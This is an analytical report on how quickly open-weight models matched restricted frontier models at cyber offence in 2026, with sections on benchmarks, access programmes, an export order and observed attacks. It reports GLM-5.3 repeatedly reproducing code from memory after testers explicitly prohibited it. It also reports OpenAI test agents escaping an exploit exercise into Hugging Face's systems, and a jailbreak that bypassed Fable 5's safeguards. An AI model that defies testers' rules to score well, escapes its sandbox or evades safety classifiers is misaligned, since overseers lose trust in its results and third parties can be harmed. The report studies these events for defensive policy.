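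Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and this time published cyber scores. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists them beside those of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June as the successor to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, narrowly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. It was well behind Mythos 5 on exploits, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench and completing 130 tasks against 247 in a six-hour version of ExploitGym.

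The CyberGym result is more striking but less informative. In CyberGym, a model gets a description of a flaw and has to make the program crash, which is an early step towards an exploit. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis of Z.ai's announcement, argues that this does not measure finding vulnerabilities, although Axios described the benchmark as a test of how well models find known ones. noze also cites a result from the CyberGym paper, in which manual review of 759 crashes confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, or one for every 84 crashes. Three leading models also score within a point of one another, so the benchmark may have become too easy to separate them.

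Z.ai compared its model with Mythos 5, but Mythos Preview is the relevant comparison for estimating the defenders' window. We can make that comparison using other testers' ExploitBench scores.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Z.ai, in eWeek |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | CAISI |
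| Leading US models (average) | 76.2% | Shen |
| Mythos 5 | 78.0% | Z.ai, in eWeek |

GLM-5.3 scores 2.8 points below Mythos Preview. The two official scores for GLM-5.2, published about two weeks apart, differ by 2.6 points, so a difference in set-up could account for nearly all of GLM-5.3's 2.8-point gap. Comparing scores from different testers is risky, but Z.ai's figure for Mythos 5 is close to the official average for the leading American models, which suggests that the testers were measuring roughly the same thing.

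GLM-5.3 is further behind on ExploitGym. It built 130 exploits with a limit of six hours per flaw, 83% of the 157 that Mythos Preview built with a limit of two hours. By its developer's own figures, GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but had not reached its level.

Z.ai's models more than doubled their ExploitBench score in two months. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, found a similar rise when it evaluated GLM-5.3 in October. It put the model's ability to develop exploits at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

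Z.ai called these abilities "emergent", which usually means they appeared as a by-product of other training. But according to Axios, the company also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The Decoder had offered distillation as an explanation for Kimi K3's failure at exploits. If practice explains much of the rise, distillation matters less, because a developer that builds its own practice tasks doesn't need to copy the skill from Claude's answers.

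Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000. We can't rank the models by these totals, because each depends on how much computing power people used in the search and how strictly they confirmed their findings.

GLM-5.3's size matters more for broad access. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it has a permissive licence and 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so an organized group could run it on far less hardware.

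### Outside assessments of GLM-5.3

The American government's assessment followed on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That ranking alone doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 had reached the Mythos level, since GLM-5.2 was also the top open-weight model in June, when it was far below Mythos Preview.

Anthropic went further on 29 September, when Fasano and colleagues announced that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived. Anthropic had justified restricting Mythos Preview by predicting that such abilities would soon spread, so it had an interest in finding them in GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 is a competitor's model, and a company doesn't usually gain by telling its customers that a free product is nearly as good as its own.

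Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 writes exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview, and that a lighter variant called Flash assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. It also says that CAISI's tests confirmed Anthropic's conclusions. AI agents wrote this summary from an article in The Decoder, and the site published it before any person had read it, so its details may be wrong. The comparison with Mythos Preview does at least fit the scores that Z.ai published.

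The agreement between Anthropic and Z.ai is weaker evidence than it seems, because both benefited if people believed that GLM-5.3 was very good at hacking. Z.ai wanted to advertise a strong model, and Anthropic wanted to warn about one. Results from testers who don't sell a competing model are more useful.

One of them was Irregular, an AI security research company. Its CyScenarioBench consists of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. A model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when an approach fails. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 moved between machines inside the simulated networks, and wrote and repaired the scripts it needed to extract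 data.

That impressive result doesn't put GLM-5.3 at the Mythos level. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

The cheating occurred in separate tests. In one, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version and spot the changes. The instructions for this test allowed the model to reproduce code from memory. In another test, Irregular explicitly prohibited this, but the model repeatedly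 did it anyway and used the code to reach correct answers.

This should lower confidence in scores for finding flaws in public code, including those of closed models, because Irregular had seen closed models use memory in the same way. CyberGym and ExploitBench also use known flaws in public software, so a model may have seen some of the answers during training. This is less of a concern for the three completed network attacks, because the cheating took place in different tests.

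### Firefox and Chrome

Epoch AI's autumn experiment largely avoided the problem of memory, because GLM-5.3 had to work from security fixes that were newer than the model. Ament and colleagues had it attack new releases of the Firefox browser. For each release, it could use only information that was public at the time, including fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published in its source code but not yet delivered to users.

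The researchers tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each Firefox release, and counted an attack as successful if visiting a web page sent a file from the visitor's computer to the attacker without a click or a download. The model succeeded against all six versions Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Mozilla now updates Firefox every week, so an attacker who needed two days could still have several days to use the attack before the next update.

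Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary testing and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. Someone starting from nothing would therefore pay much more than $1,000 for the first attack, though probably less than Epoch AI spent if they skipped the careful experiment. Later attacks would cost far less, as would attacks by other groups if the first group shared its tools.

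Six successes out of six may overstate how reliable the method is. The attacks on the most recent versions all depended on the same additional unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, and Firefox 159.0 fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make later attacks of the same kind harder, so the experiment is better evidence about Firefox in September and October than about Firefox in December.

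GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, although Epoch AI spent around another $100,000 on the attempt. This seems to contradict the $20.40 attack on Chrome that Le Fil IA attributes to Anthropic's tests. The two results would be compatible if Anthropic gave the model an older version of Chrome with a known flaw, as ExploitBench does, because that is much easier than attacking the current release. Attackers care most about the current release because most people use it.

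Ament and colleagues warn that their failure isn't strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure also doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is below the Mythos level. Mythos Preview's best-known Chrome results come from ExploitBench, which ends at code execution inside the browser's JavaScript engine. An attacker who gets that far still has to break out of the browser's other protections. We would need to know how Mythos Preview does on Epoch AI's task to tell whether GLM-5.3 fell short of it.

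The successes are more informative. When Cloudflare tested frontier models in the spring, the models other than Mythos Preview tended to stop after describing a bug. GLM-5.3 kept going after Firefox's protections blocked its first attempt. It worked out why attempts had crashed, dropped approaches that weren't working, and combined several stages into one attack. This kind of work had set Mythos Preview apart in April, and by October a model anyone could download was doing it against current software. The hosting companies' safeguards did not block it.

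### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November. On 8 December AISI reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform comparably to Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges.

The new ranges are harder than The Last Ones. Doing Life, the easiest, is a small corporate network that AISI secured to meet basic official guidance. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that every machine ran antivirus software and that AISI had disabled weaker login methods. Both models used the same harness and hacking tools and had no internet access.

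*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the Doing Life network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither completed Zero Energy, the hardest range. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed it in tests AISI reported a week earlier.

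These samples are too small to show which model is better. If Mythos 5's true success rate on Doing Life were 40% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's were only 20%, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still do at least as well about 22% of the time when each model made ten attempts. "Comparable" therefore means that AISI found no clear difference, though a fairly large one could exist. The result on the harder version points in the same direction, but it adds little because there was only one success.

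A successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker with a 30% success rate would pay about $140 per completed attack, and somewhat more if failures run longer. Both figures are tiny compared with what a company can lose in a ransomware attack.

As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks. A human team that noticed the intrusion could cut off a machine or reset a password, forcing the model to start again. AISI wrote that neither version of Doing Life "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network". But many small organizations don't have a well-defended network, so this limitation matters less for them.

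AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it. The comparison therefore understates the difference for criminals, who could get Kimi K3.1 Pro as tested but couldn't get Mythos 5 without its safeguards.

Mythos 5 is also a later model than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI describes its improvement on cyber benchmarks as modest, though its ExploitBench score of 78.0%, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, suggests it may be considerably better at exploits. Either way, a model that equals Mythos 5 on a hardened network has very probably reached the Mythos level for network attacks. The main doubt is whether so few attempts are enough to show that the model equals Mythos 5.

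AISI's comparison is much weaker evidence about exploits, because the designers build a route through each range and a model can complete one without being able to break into a modern browser. Kimi K3 had finished The Last Ones in July but failed on every browser flaw in ExploitBench. Based on Moonshot's own early benchmark figures, Ament and colleagues thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at attacks like those on Firefox. If so, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be at or above the Mythos level on both ranges and exploits.

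### August or November

When an open-weight model reached the Mythos level depends mostly on the ability in question. For exploits, the best candidate is GLM-5.3, whose weights came out around the end of August, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. For attacks on whole networks, the best candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, just under seven months after the announcement.

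The case against the August date is that GLM-5.3 never quite equalled Mythos Preview. It scored slightly lower on ExploitBench, built fewer exploits on ExploitGym despite having more time, and is five points behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. It also failed against Chrome and completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios. August is even harder to defend if the standard is the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). November is therefore the better date if reaching the Mythos level requires equal or better results on most tests.

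A small shortfall matters little to attackers, however, because a group that can run GLM-5.3 as often as it likes can make up for a somewhat lower success rate with more attempts. The six attacks on Firefox also show that the model was good enough to do serious harm. The end of August is therefore the better date for exploits, although GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview and did not overtake it. A single date for all offensive abilities would have to be November, which would have been two months too late for a browser developer.

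In both cases, the test results were published weeks after the weights. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 almost three weeks after the weights became available, and Epoch AI's results took about two months. AISI published its comparison 34 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download. Defenders who waited for an official finding before acting would have given attackers a head start of several weeks each time.

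## Restricted release as a case study: whether access programmes and export orders bought time

Withholding a model helps defenders only if it delays attackers and defenders use the delay to fix their systems. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and the US government all restricted models with strong cyber abilities. The evidence on how much defenders fixed is fairly good, but there is very little on how long the restrictions delayed attackers.

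### Project Glasswing

From 7 April, Anthropic's access programme, Project Glasswing, gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that build or maintain widely used software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic expanded the programme in early June. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the expansion added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that Anthropic widened access again in October, when it merged Glasswing with its separate scheme for vetted security professionals and created three tiers of access.

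After the first month, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (those rated high or critical). Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. By October the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). This total may not be comparable with the first, which counted only serious vulnerabilities.

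The best evidence that the restricted model itself made a difference comes from Firefox. According to Anthropic, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150, more than ten times its total for version 148, when it used Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the change of model probably doesn't account for the whole increase.

### OpenAI's tiers

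OpenAI sold its models widely and mostly restricted what they would do for a given user. In February, two months before Glasswing, it started Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives users fewer refusals if they prove their identity and defensive purpose. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI extended the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave the highest tier a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. It announced these changes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), where it objected to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

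OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of how the access tiers worked in May. When a user asked for an exploit for a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for vetted users wrote one and tested it on a practice server. When the user then asked to run the exploit against a live system, the version for vetted users also refused. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group protecting critical infrastructure, complied.

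In August OpenAI reorganized this access under Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general model, and Daybreak Red provides specialized models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the public model completed 1.5% of a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits, while the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue helps with reviewing code and investigating incidents, but a defender who wants to know whether attackers could exploit a flaw will often need Red.

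### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to users who already had Mythos Preview. The public could therefore use a Mythos-class model for ordinary work 63 days after the April announcement, but its offensive abilities stayed restricted.

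The split depends on classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block anything that might help an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. As a result, an attacker who finds a small weakness usually gains only something harmless. The greater danger is a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

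This arrangement spares ordinary users most of the burden of a restriction, but it creates a new risk of jailbreaks. Anyone could try to jailbreak Fable 5 from the day it went on sale, whereas attackers can't do this to a model they can't query. Three days after release, a jailbreak report led the US government to intervene.

### Nineteen days in June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

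On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Ordinary customers had been without access for about 19 days and the selected US organizations for about 14. Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's foreign partners when the controls ended.

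A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they lacked. But the claim comes from the company that the order hurt. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the order, so outsiders can't compare Anthropic's claim with the government's view.

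A short suspension is defensible as a precaution, because officials who learn of a bypass in one of the world's strongest hacking models can't immediately know how far it extends. Anthropic also used the time to train a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it causes more refusals in ordinary coding. But nationality was a poor criterion for restricting access, because a jailbreak works for anyone who uses it. An order limited to foreigners would have cut off defenders in allied countries and left domestic criminals with access.

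Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 four days into the suspension. Four days is too short to train a model, so the order didn't cause the release, and an order to an American company couldn't have prevented it. GLM-5.2 was well below the Mythos level, but it had few safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. For two weeks, anyone could download a fairly capable model that helped with attacks, while defenders couldn't use the strongest American one. A security researcher told Axios that such restrictions could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what was coming.

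### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks while selected partners tested the model. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted by Baptista and Chen for Reuters, believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users.

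A restricted release can give partners time to find and fix flaws before everyone has the model. Safeguards the developer adds in the meantime are less useful, since Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time in its September tests.

Z.ai also appears to have undercut its own delay. It published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the full model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Flash has 320 billion parameters, while the full model has 753 billion and needs much more hardware. If Flash is as good at attacking browsers as Anthropic's tests reportedly found, attackers with modest resources may have gained more from it than from the full model.

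### Whether restricted models leaked

The best-documented leak began on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since that day (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). They belonged to a Discord group that looks for information about unreleased AI models. One was reportedly a contractor for another company (Fortune, 2026), and the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models (The Next Web).

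Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems, and that it had no evidence its own systems were affected. The allegation of access is fairly well supported, since the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group's claim that it didn't use the model for hacking is harder to check, because its members would have reason to say so even if it were false.

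None of these reports involves stolen weights. Anthropic can close an account or a supplier's connection, but it couldn't recall a copied model. The leak gave access to only a handful of people, which is far from broad access, so it did not end the defenders' window. But it shows that a restriction can fail on its first day without the public hearing of it for two weeks. Criminals might have kept the access secret for longer, since they would have had no reason to contact a journalist.

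Restricted release can also fail without any outsider obtaining the model. That summer, OpenAI's test agents escaped from an exploit-building exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. An access list offers no protection against this, because it only limits who outside the developer can use the model.

### For and against choosing the defenders

A few dozen companies maintain browsers, operating systems and network equipment that billions of people use, so supporters of access programmes argue that giving those companies a restricted model can protect many people who never use it. Anthropic called the result an "asymmetric advantage" for defenders. Supporters also argue that without the restriction, attackers would start searching the same code on the same day as defenders.

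Critics reply that much important software has no large company behind it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. Z.ai used this argument against Anthropic, saying small teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Even government agencies could be left out. According to Tech Brew (2026), the Discord group had access to Mythos Preview before CISA, the American agency responsible for civilian cyber defence.

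OpenAI tries to reach smaller organizations through the security firms that already protect them. The firms use OpenAI's models on their customers' systems, but the customers don't get the models themselves, as *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) explains. This way, OpenAI doesn't have to vet every hospital and school. The arrangement doesn't help organizations that can't afford a security firm, and most open-source volunteers don't have one. For those volunteers, OpenAI pays researchers to check reports and prepare fixes in a scheme called Patch the Planet, which more than 30 projects had joined by June.

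Admitting more defenders also makes leaks more likely. If each organization independently has a 1% chance of leaking access (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among n organizations is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 39% for 50 organizations and 87% for 200. Contractors and suppliers also have access, so the list of partners understates how many people could leak it. Critics complain both that programmes are too small and that they leak, but fixing either problem worsens the other. Excluding defenders seems to me the more serious problem, because developers can shut off leaked access. OpenAI's precautions, such as requiring hardware security keys on individual accounts from September, make it safer to admit more defenders.

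The remaining objection is that attackers can turn published fixes into exploits, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. Suppose a share s of users install the fix before attackers have an exploit based on it, and attackers build one with probability g. If nobody publishes a fix, attackers find the flaw themselves with probability f, and all users are exposed. Publishing then reduces the expected number of exposed users if

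(1 − s) × g < f

If 80% of users install a fix in time and attackers build an exploit half the time, publishing the fix leaves the average user with a 10% risk of being exposed to a working exploit. Publishing is better if attackers had more than a 10% chance of finding the flaw on their own. Their chance might be lower than that for an obscure flaw early in the window, but it exceeds 10% for more and more flaws as attackers get better models. This is a reason to publish fixes before the window closes, and to help slow users first.

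Some critics think governments should work on securing systems instead of restricting models. Lawfare published the view that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Under the idea of an adaptation buffer, bad actors also get these models eventually, but a few months of delay matter more. The value of that delay depends on how much of it restriction actually added.

### The missing comparison

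The delay a restriction caused is the time between when attackers would have gained broad access without it and when they actually did. Only the actual date can be observed. For exploits, it was arguably the end of August, when the GLM-5.3 weights came out.

The second date depends on what Anthropic would have done instead. If it had sold Mythos Preview without safeguards on 7 April, attackers would have had it that day, so the restriction delayed them by almost five months. A more realistic alternative is a public release with safeguards, which is how OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. Attackers would then have needed a good jailbreak. If finding one had taken until September, the restriction caused no delay, because GLM-5.3 would have arrived first. The restriction could therefore have delayed attackers by anywhere from zero to nearly five months.

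Restriction might also have delayed GLM-5.3, by preventing Z.ai from training on Mythos Preview's answers. AISI found that open-weight models usually trailed by four to seven months, and GLM-5.3 arrived within that range, so we can't distinguish a delay of a month or two from normal variation. Publicity may have sped up rivals by giving them a target. The Chinese security company 360 was already advertising a system it said was equal to Mythos in June, though nobody had independently verified the claim.

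The export order is no easier to judge, because nobody knows whether attackers would have used Fable 5 in those 19 days. Z.ai's delay is the case where we know most about what would have happened otherwise, because the company had a finished model and said how long it would hold it back. But since Flash was released early, the delay may have held some attackers back for less than the full two weeks.

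Researchers could learn more by comparing similar organizations inside and outside a programme, ideally one that admitted organizations in random order. The comparison would show whether members fixed more flaws. It wouldn't show how long the window would have been without the restriction, since both groups face the same attackers.

### Found, reported, fixed, installed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the people who run the software install a fix, and most of Glasswing's open-source findings had not reached that stage. Separately from its partners' work, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In its figures for 22 May, the numbers shrink at each step.

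| Stage, for flaws rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model believed it had found | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Checking each report and writing a fix both take skilled people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier found it strange that almost nothing had been patched and criticized the company for withholding details. Anthropic answered part of this in its update. By convention, finders keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch, and most of the reports were newer than that.

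That explanation worked in May but is weaker for the autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 fixes in November, only 15 more than in September, although total findings had grown by nearly 12,000 to 37,966. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and has been sceptical of Glasswing throughout, but it took these numbers from Anthropic's records.

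Counts vary widely, partly because they use different denominators. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives a count of the ledger from September, and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures from the end of November.

| Date | Flaws counted | Fixed | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
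| 22 May | 530 high or critical, reported to maintainers | 75 | 14% | Anthropic |
| 22 May | 1,596 reported to maintainers | 97 | 6% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| 8 September | 2,736 in the public ledger | 202 | 7% | Garrity |
| 9 November | 7,349 made public | 217 | 3% | VulnCheck |
| 30 November | 5,087 in 680 projects | 629 | 12% | EconoTimes |

Fixes probably didn't triple in three weeks in November. The two counts may use different definitions, or Anthropic may have updated its records late. Anthropic had also warned in May that it was missing patches that maintainers made without announcing them. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, so it would be unfair to divide by all 37,966 findings, which would give a share of 0.6%. On any of these counts, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in seven of the flaws.

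Some of the rest may not need fixing. VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and that Anthropic had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates.

Organizations that own their code did much better. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Its customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. OpenAI reported in June that people had marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed, and that the tool had automatically marked about 500,000 more. The severity of these flaws is unknown, so the totals can't be compared with Glasswing's. Still, having someone with the authority and time to change the code seems to have mattered at least as much as having the restricted model.

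None of these figures measures patch installation. CyberScoop's *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos* describes a joint report by three security organizations, which expected attackers to benefit more than defenders in the near term because patching is slow. A large company has to test and approve an update before installing it, while an attacker can try a new tool straight away.

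The delays leave less time for useful searching than the length of the window suggests:

useful search time = window − time to verify − time to patch − time to install

If the window ran from 7 April to the end of August, it lasted 146 days. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and we assume another three weeks for verification. For a browser that updates within a week, defenders then had 104 days to find a flaw and still protect users before the window closed. For a utility that installs the fix 90 days after its release, they had 21. Z.ai's two-week delay accounts for 14 of those 21 days, so a short delay can matter a lot to the slowest defenders, provided that someone has already found the flaws. Anthropic's average probably covers only flaws that maintainers did patch, which would make both the 104-day and 21-day figures too high.

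For some equipment, restricted release gives defenders no useful time. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, points to forgotten firmware and to routers whose manufacturers went out of business long ago. A restricted model can find the flaws in such a router, but no one is left to write the fix, so its owner has to replace it.

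## What attackers have been seen doing

Observed attacks are the only direct evidence that the defenders' window has closed, because an open-weight release makes a capability available to attackers but doesn't show that any of them have used it successfully. This evidence is hard to interpret. Outsiders hear about few attacks, usually late, and seldom learn which model the attackers used.

### What investigators can see

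Most victims don't disclose attacks, and the agencies that help them usually keep their identity confidential. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers were using autonomous AI tools against governments and critical infrastructure worldwide. The warning named no victims and gave no number of incidents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), so readers can't tell from it how fast the threat is growing.

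Identifying the model is even harder. The victim's investigators see network traffic, commands and leftover files, which many different models could have produced. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the analysts inferred this from the exploit's code, which included a made-up severity score and textbook formatting. Such clues can show that a model helped, but not how capable it was.

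Investigators can usually identify the model attackers used only if the attackers worked through an account that its developer could inspect, or left one of their own servers open to the internet. These cases mainly involve careless attackers. Investigators would miss an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware, as Saxe feared, so the public record probably leaves out many of the attackers who matter most for estimating the window.

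A rise in disclosed flaws can't be attributed to attackers alone, because defenders search with the same models. Google's analysts found that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Project Glasswing's partners were searching during much of that period, and the flaws they found count as disclosures too.

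The number of zero-days that attackers exploit is a better measure. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August. If exploited zero-days turned up independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 37 years. But they come in clusters, since one campaign can use several, and better detection also raises the count. Even so, the rise is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

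The attackers couldn't have run GLM-5.3 themselves, because Z.ai published the weights only around the end of August. They must have used weaker open models or closed ones, or found the flaws without AI.

### Familiar attacks at higher speed

The first well-documented case predates the defenders' window. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude against about 30 organizations. Because the attackers were using its own service, Anthropic could estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, people reportedly stepped in only for strategic decisions, such as choosing targets and approving data theft. The paper adds that some researchers doubt the campaign was as autonomous or as successful as reported.

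The share of the work done by an agent also doesn't measure autonomy well, because an agent can run hundreds of routine scans while a person makes the three decisions on which the attack depends. The campaign took place in September 2025, about seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't have required Mythos-level ability.

Almost a year later, in late summer 2026, Unit 42 was investigating an intrusion at a customer. The attacker had got in, moved through the network, gained higher privileges and stolen information. According to CyberScoop, the attacker used an agentic framework to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses in under ten hours. Cybersecurity Dive describes them as 50 "vulnerabilities and attack paths", which could mean far fewer than 50 applications. Rubin estimated that exploiting them would have taken at least ten days before AI. If people work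 eight hours a day, the attacker was about eight times as fast as a human team.

Neither account names the model. The speed impressed Rubin, but an attacker can gain speed by running many ordinary agents at once. Rubin's colleague Sherrod DeGrippo said attackers were already using AI at every stage of an attack, but still "piece by piece by piece". Older models in a good harness would explain the case at least as well as a new level of ability would.

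Much less evidence is available on the August campaign in Asia. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) states in a single sentence that by mid-August suspected Chinese actors had "reportedly deployed autonomous capabilities" against several government organizations in one country. It doesn't name the country or describe the method, which leaves too little detail to support any conclusion about models.

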